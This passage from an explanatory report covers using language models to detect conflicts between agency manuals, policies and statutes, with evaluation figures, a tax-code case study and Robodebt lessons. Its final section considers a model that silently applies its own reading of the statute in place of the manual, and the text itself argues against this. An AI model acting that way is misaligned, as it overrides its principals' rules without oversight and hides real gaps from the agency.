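|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given the pair, cascade | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| Given the pair, judge from the retrieval method | 0.731 | 0.789 | 0.432 | 0.654 |
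| Must find the pair, cascade | 0.615 | 0.561 | 0.273 | 0.472 |
| Must find the pair, retrieval with Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.418 | 0.668 | 0.207 | 0.457 |
| Must find the pair, retrieval with Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.262 | 0.525 |

When given two conflicting sections, the cascade detected the conflict in 23 of 26 cases. When it had to find the sections in the documents itself, it detected 16 of the 26. Retrieval scored lower, at 0.418 to 0.462 depending on the judge, because the search ranked the conflicting section in its top ten results only 57 per cent of the time. Changing the judge or switching to keyword search made little difference.

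Retrieval did better on redundant pairs because duplicates share their wording. Conflicting rules sometimes do too. Two rules in the police library required 20 hours and 16 hours of the same thing, and each was the other's nearest neighbour. But retrieval missed another conflict. Under one section, narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, while another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs. A narcotics officer on such a job cannot obey both, yet neither section was among the other's top 20 results. Similarity measures how much two passages have in common overall, but a conflict can depend on one detail, and recognising it may take an inference, here that an extra-duty job takes place off duty.

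The 0.615 comes from only 26 conflicts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.78, and the retrieval rate comes from only 14. Models produced the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. Baker and colleagues describe the absolute figures as optimistic because they tuned the system on the same 302 pairs. They also selected candidate pairs by shared terms, so the test excludes conflicts between passages with no words in common, where retrieval might do worse.

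The recall figures don't reflect the burden of false alarms. When given the pairs, the cascade flagged 57 conflicts, of which 23 were real, a precision of 0.404. About 9 per cent of the test pairs were conflicts. If conflicts were ten times rarer, as they might well be in a real manual, a reviewer would find about 2 real conflicts among 36 flags.

The system is cheap enough that an agency could repeat a check after each amendment. Retrieval audited most of the department's library in five minutes for $13. The cascade compared one procedure with two others, 885 sections in all, for $1.60. Baker and colleagues estimate that comparing one procedure with the whole library would take about an hour and cost $40 to $80. A clean result doesn't prove that there are no conflicts, since the cascade missed 10 of the 26 known ones.

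### From one library to the statute

Policy Central compares sections within one library, and when two conflict, either may need changing. An agency comparing its manual with a statute knows that the manual must change, but it needs a more careful test for conflicts.

A clerk can obey both clause 12.4 and the statute by waiting 15 days, since the clause requires at least 14. A tool that looked only for rules that nobody could follow together might therefore miss this problem. It needs to check whether a clerk can follow the manual and still breach the statute, as happens when a clerk denies a claim on the 15th day. One of the prompts Baker and colleagues use tests whether obeying the first policy would breach the second. The manual would have to come first, because obeying the statute never breaches clause 12.4.

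Finding duties that the manual omits needs another approach, because the manual has no passage to pair with the statute. Software would have to list each duty the statute places on the agency and look for a clause in the manual that carries it out. A duty without a match might be a gap, or the search might have missed the clause. The list could also be incomplete. When asked to extract requirements, Policy Central's cheap model tended to skip rules written as plain descriptions, such as "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week".

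*What Is the Law?* (Surani et al., 2025) describes STARA, a system developed by Stanford researchers for listing every provision of a given kind in an entire legal code, such as those that require an agency to file a report. San Francisco used it to look for outdated reporting duties in its own code. STARA surveys one body of law and does not check whether guidance complies with it, so its accuracy would indicate only how complete an agency's list of duties is likely to be.

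*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had built software to identify federal regulations that statutes did not require. An employee at the housing department told the newspaper that the software had misread the law in several places. This is one person's account and gives no error rate. It also concerns a search for rules to abolish, where wrongly flagging a rule can remove a lawful protection.

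### An inconsistency the model had to be shown

Comparing guidance with the statute is even harder when the statute is unclear. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a known flaw in section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The limit is $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a couple who both qualify. People who have to move early, such as for a new job, get a reduced limit. For couples, the reduction applies to one limit or the other, "whichever is applicable", but the section doesn't specify which one applies when only one spouse fully qualifies.

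In the test case, a husband had owned and lived in the house for years, while his wife had lived there for only one of the required two years. One reading adds the husband's full $250,000 to half of the wife's, for a total of $375,000. The other starts from the joint limit of $500,000.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the text of section 121 and tried three prompts. They first asked it to find any inconsistencies, and it missed this one. They then told it that two rules both applied in some situation and gave different outcomes, and it named the wrong rules. It explained the problem only when the third prompt quoted "whichever is applicable". Adding a version of the section written as computer code did not change which prompts worked.

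The researchers tested only one flaw and ran each prompt once, on a model that is now old. Newer models may well find the flaw unaided. Still, the result resembles the one from the police library, where models judged a pair well but had trouble finding it. An agency shouldn't expect much from asking a model whether anything in a chapter is unlawful. The model is more likely to find the flaw if asked specifically about clause 12.4 and the notice section.

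Yadamsuren and colleagues had more success with a program that calculated the exemption under both readings and reported every case in which they differed. The program always produces the same result from the same facts, which a language model doesn't guarantee. But its first version contained only one reading. The researchers corrected it with help from GPT-5 and a legal scholar's earlier formal model of the same section, so the program could compare the readings only after people had identified both. For clause 12.4, a program needs only to check whether 14 is less than 15. The method would suit the parts of a manual that contain rates, thresholds and deadlines, but would be little use on "good cause".

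Section 121 also shows why a model needs more than the statute. A federal regulation has since settled the question for couples by adding the two individual limits together. An auditor who compared the tax authority's guidance with the statute alone could report a gap that the regulation had already closed.

### Training on past decisions

Supporters of fine-tuning might reply that it could expose the gap between the manual and what staff do. The agency would train a model on thousands of decided claims until it could predict the outcome of a new one, then compare the model's predictions with the manual. If the model predicted denial for a claimant whose bus broke down, even though the manual accepted transport failures as good cause, the agency would have found an unwritten practice. Retrieval from the manual could not reveal this practice because it isn't in the text.

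No experiment supports this argument yet. None of the studies described here has compared a model's predictions with a manual to see whether the differences were real.

The agency can find many gaps without a model. If its case system stores the dates of interviews and denials, it can count how many denials each office made before the 16th day. Baker and colleagues cite a system that checks purchase records against procurement policy directly. Training would be more useful where the reasons are in free text, as they usually are for missed interviews.

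A fine-tuned model's predictions can still mislead. Claims that mention buses may come mostly from one office with a strict manager, so the model may have learned how that office decides claims. Decisions made before an amendment would teach the model the old rule and make lawful past practice look like a breach. The model can help choose which files to review, but someone would have to read the files behind each suspicious prediction.

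The larger weakness is that past decisions reflect whatever law staff believed they were applying. Under Robodebt, practice and procedure agreed, so a model trained on the decisions would have shown no gap between them. The contrary evidence was in the tribunal's few rulings. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts. Even if the tribunal had cancelled all five of the debts it would have handled in a training set of 10,000, a model that always predicted a valid debt would have matched the recorded outcome 99.95 per cent of the time.

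A retrieval system could have given one of those rulings as much prominence as the procedure if someone had indexed it. The Royal Commission recommended that DSS maintain a system for identifying significant tribunal decisions and bringing them to its secretary's attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with important legal conclusions. Both measures would also make rulings available for a model to retrieve. A ruling for one claimant doesn't necessarily bind the agency in other cases, but a series of rulings against the same procedure is a strong reason to ask a lawyer about it.

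### What the model should do with a gap

Suppose the model has both the manual and the statute in its context and finds that clause 12.4 falls a day short. It could follow the manual, follow the statute, or report the difference.

There are good reasons to follow the manual. Staff have to apply it, claimants in different offices should get the same treatment, and a language model has no authority to declare a procedure unlawful. But a system that has information about the 15-day rule and still answers "14 days" without comment will help the agency unlawfully deny many claims.

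Following the statute would give the right result here. But the cascade was wrong about more than half of the conflicts it flagged, and a regulation or court ruling that isn't in the prompt may have settled the matter. A model that applied its own reading of the statute without telling anyone would sometimes replace a lawful rule in the manual with a wrong one. It would also hide real gaps from the agency, because clerks would get the right number and nobody would correct the clause.

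Reporting suspected conflicts is better, but not all the reports should go to the clerk. If conflicts are as rare as in the calculation above, there would be about 15 false alarms for each real conflict, and clerks would soon ignore all the alarms. Suspected conflicts found in an audit can instead go to a lawyer, who confirms or rejects each one and records the result with the clause.

De Martim argues for a similar division of work, in which legal experts or the authorities, rather than the retrieval system, detect conflicts between legal rules. If they have recorded a conflict that is still unresolved, the system should show it whenever it returns either rule. His argument is theoretical and perhaps too strict about detection, since a model could suggest pairs of rules for a lawyer to read without taking authority away from anyone. His rule for what users see is sound. A clerk who asks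 about a missed interview would then read something like: "Clause 12.4 sets a wait of 14 days. The legal office has recorded a conflict with the statute, which requires 15. Do not deny the claim before the 16th day."

That answer is easy to give because a clerk can satisfy both rules by waiting one more day. Other gaps force the clerk to breach one of the rules, such as when the statute requires payment within 30 days but the manual first requires a check that takes 40. The system should refer these cases to someone with the authority to decide.

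It also matters who receives the report. DSS had legal advice against averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, but the scheme did not end until five years after that advice. Better detection would not have helped if the warning had gone only to the officials promoting the scheme. An agency could send confirmed gaps to its chief lawyer and an outside auditor as well as the unit that wrote the procedure, and set a date by which someone has to amend clause 12.4 or explain in writing why it is lawful.
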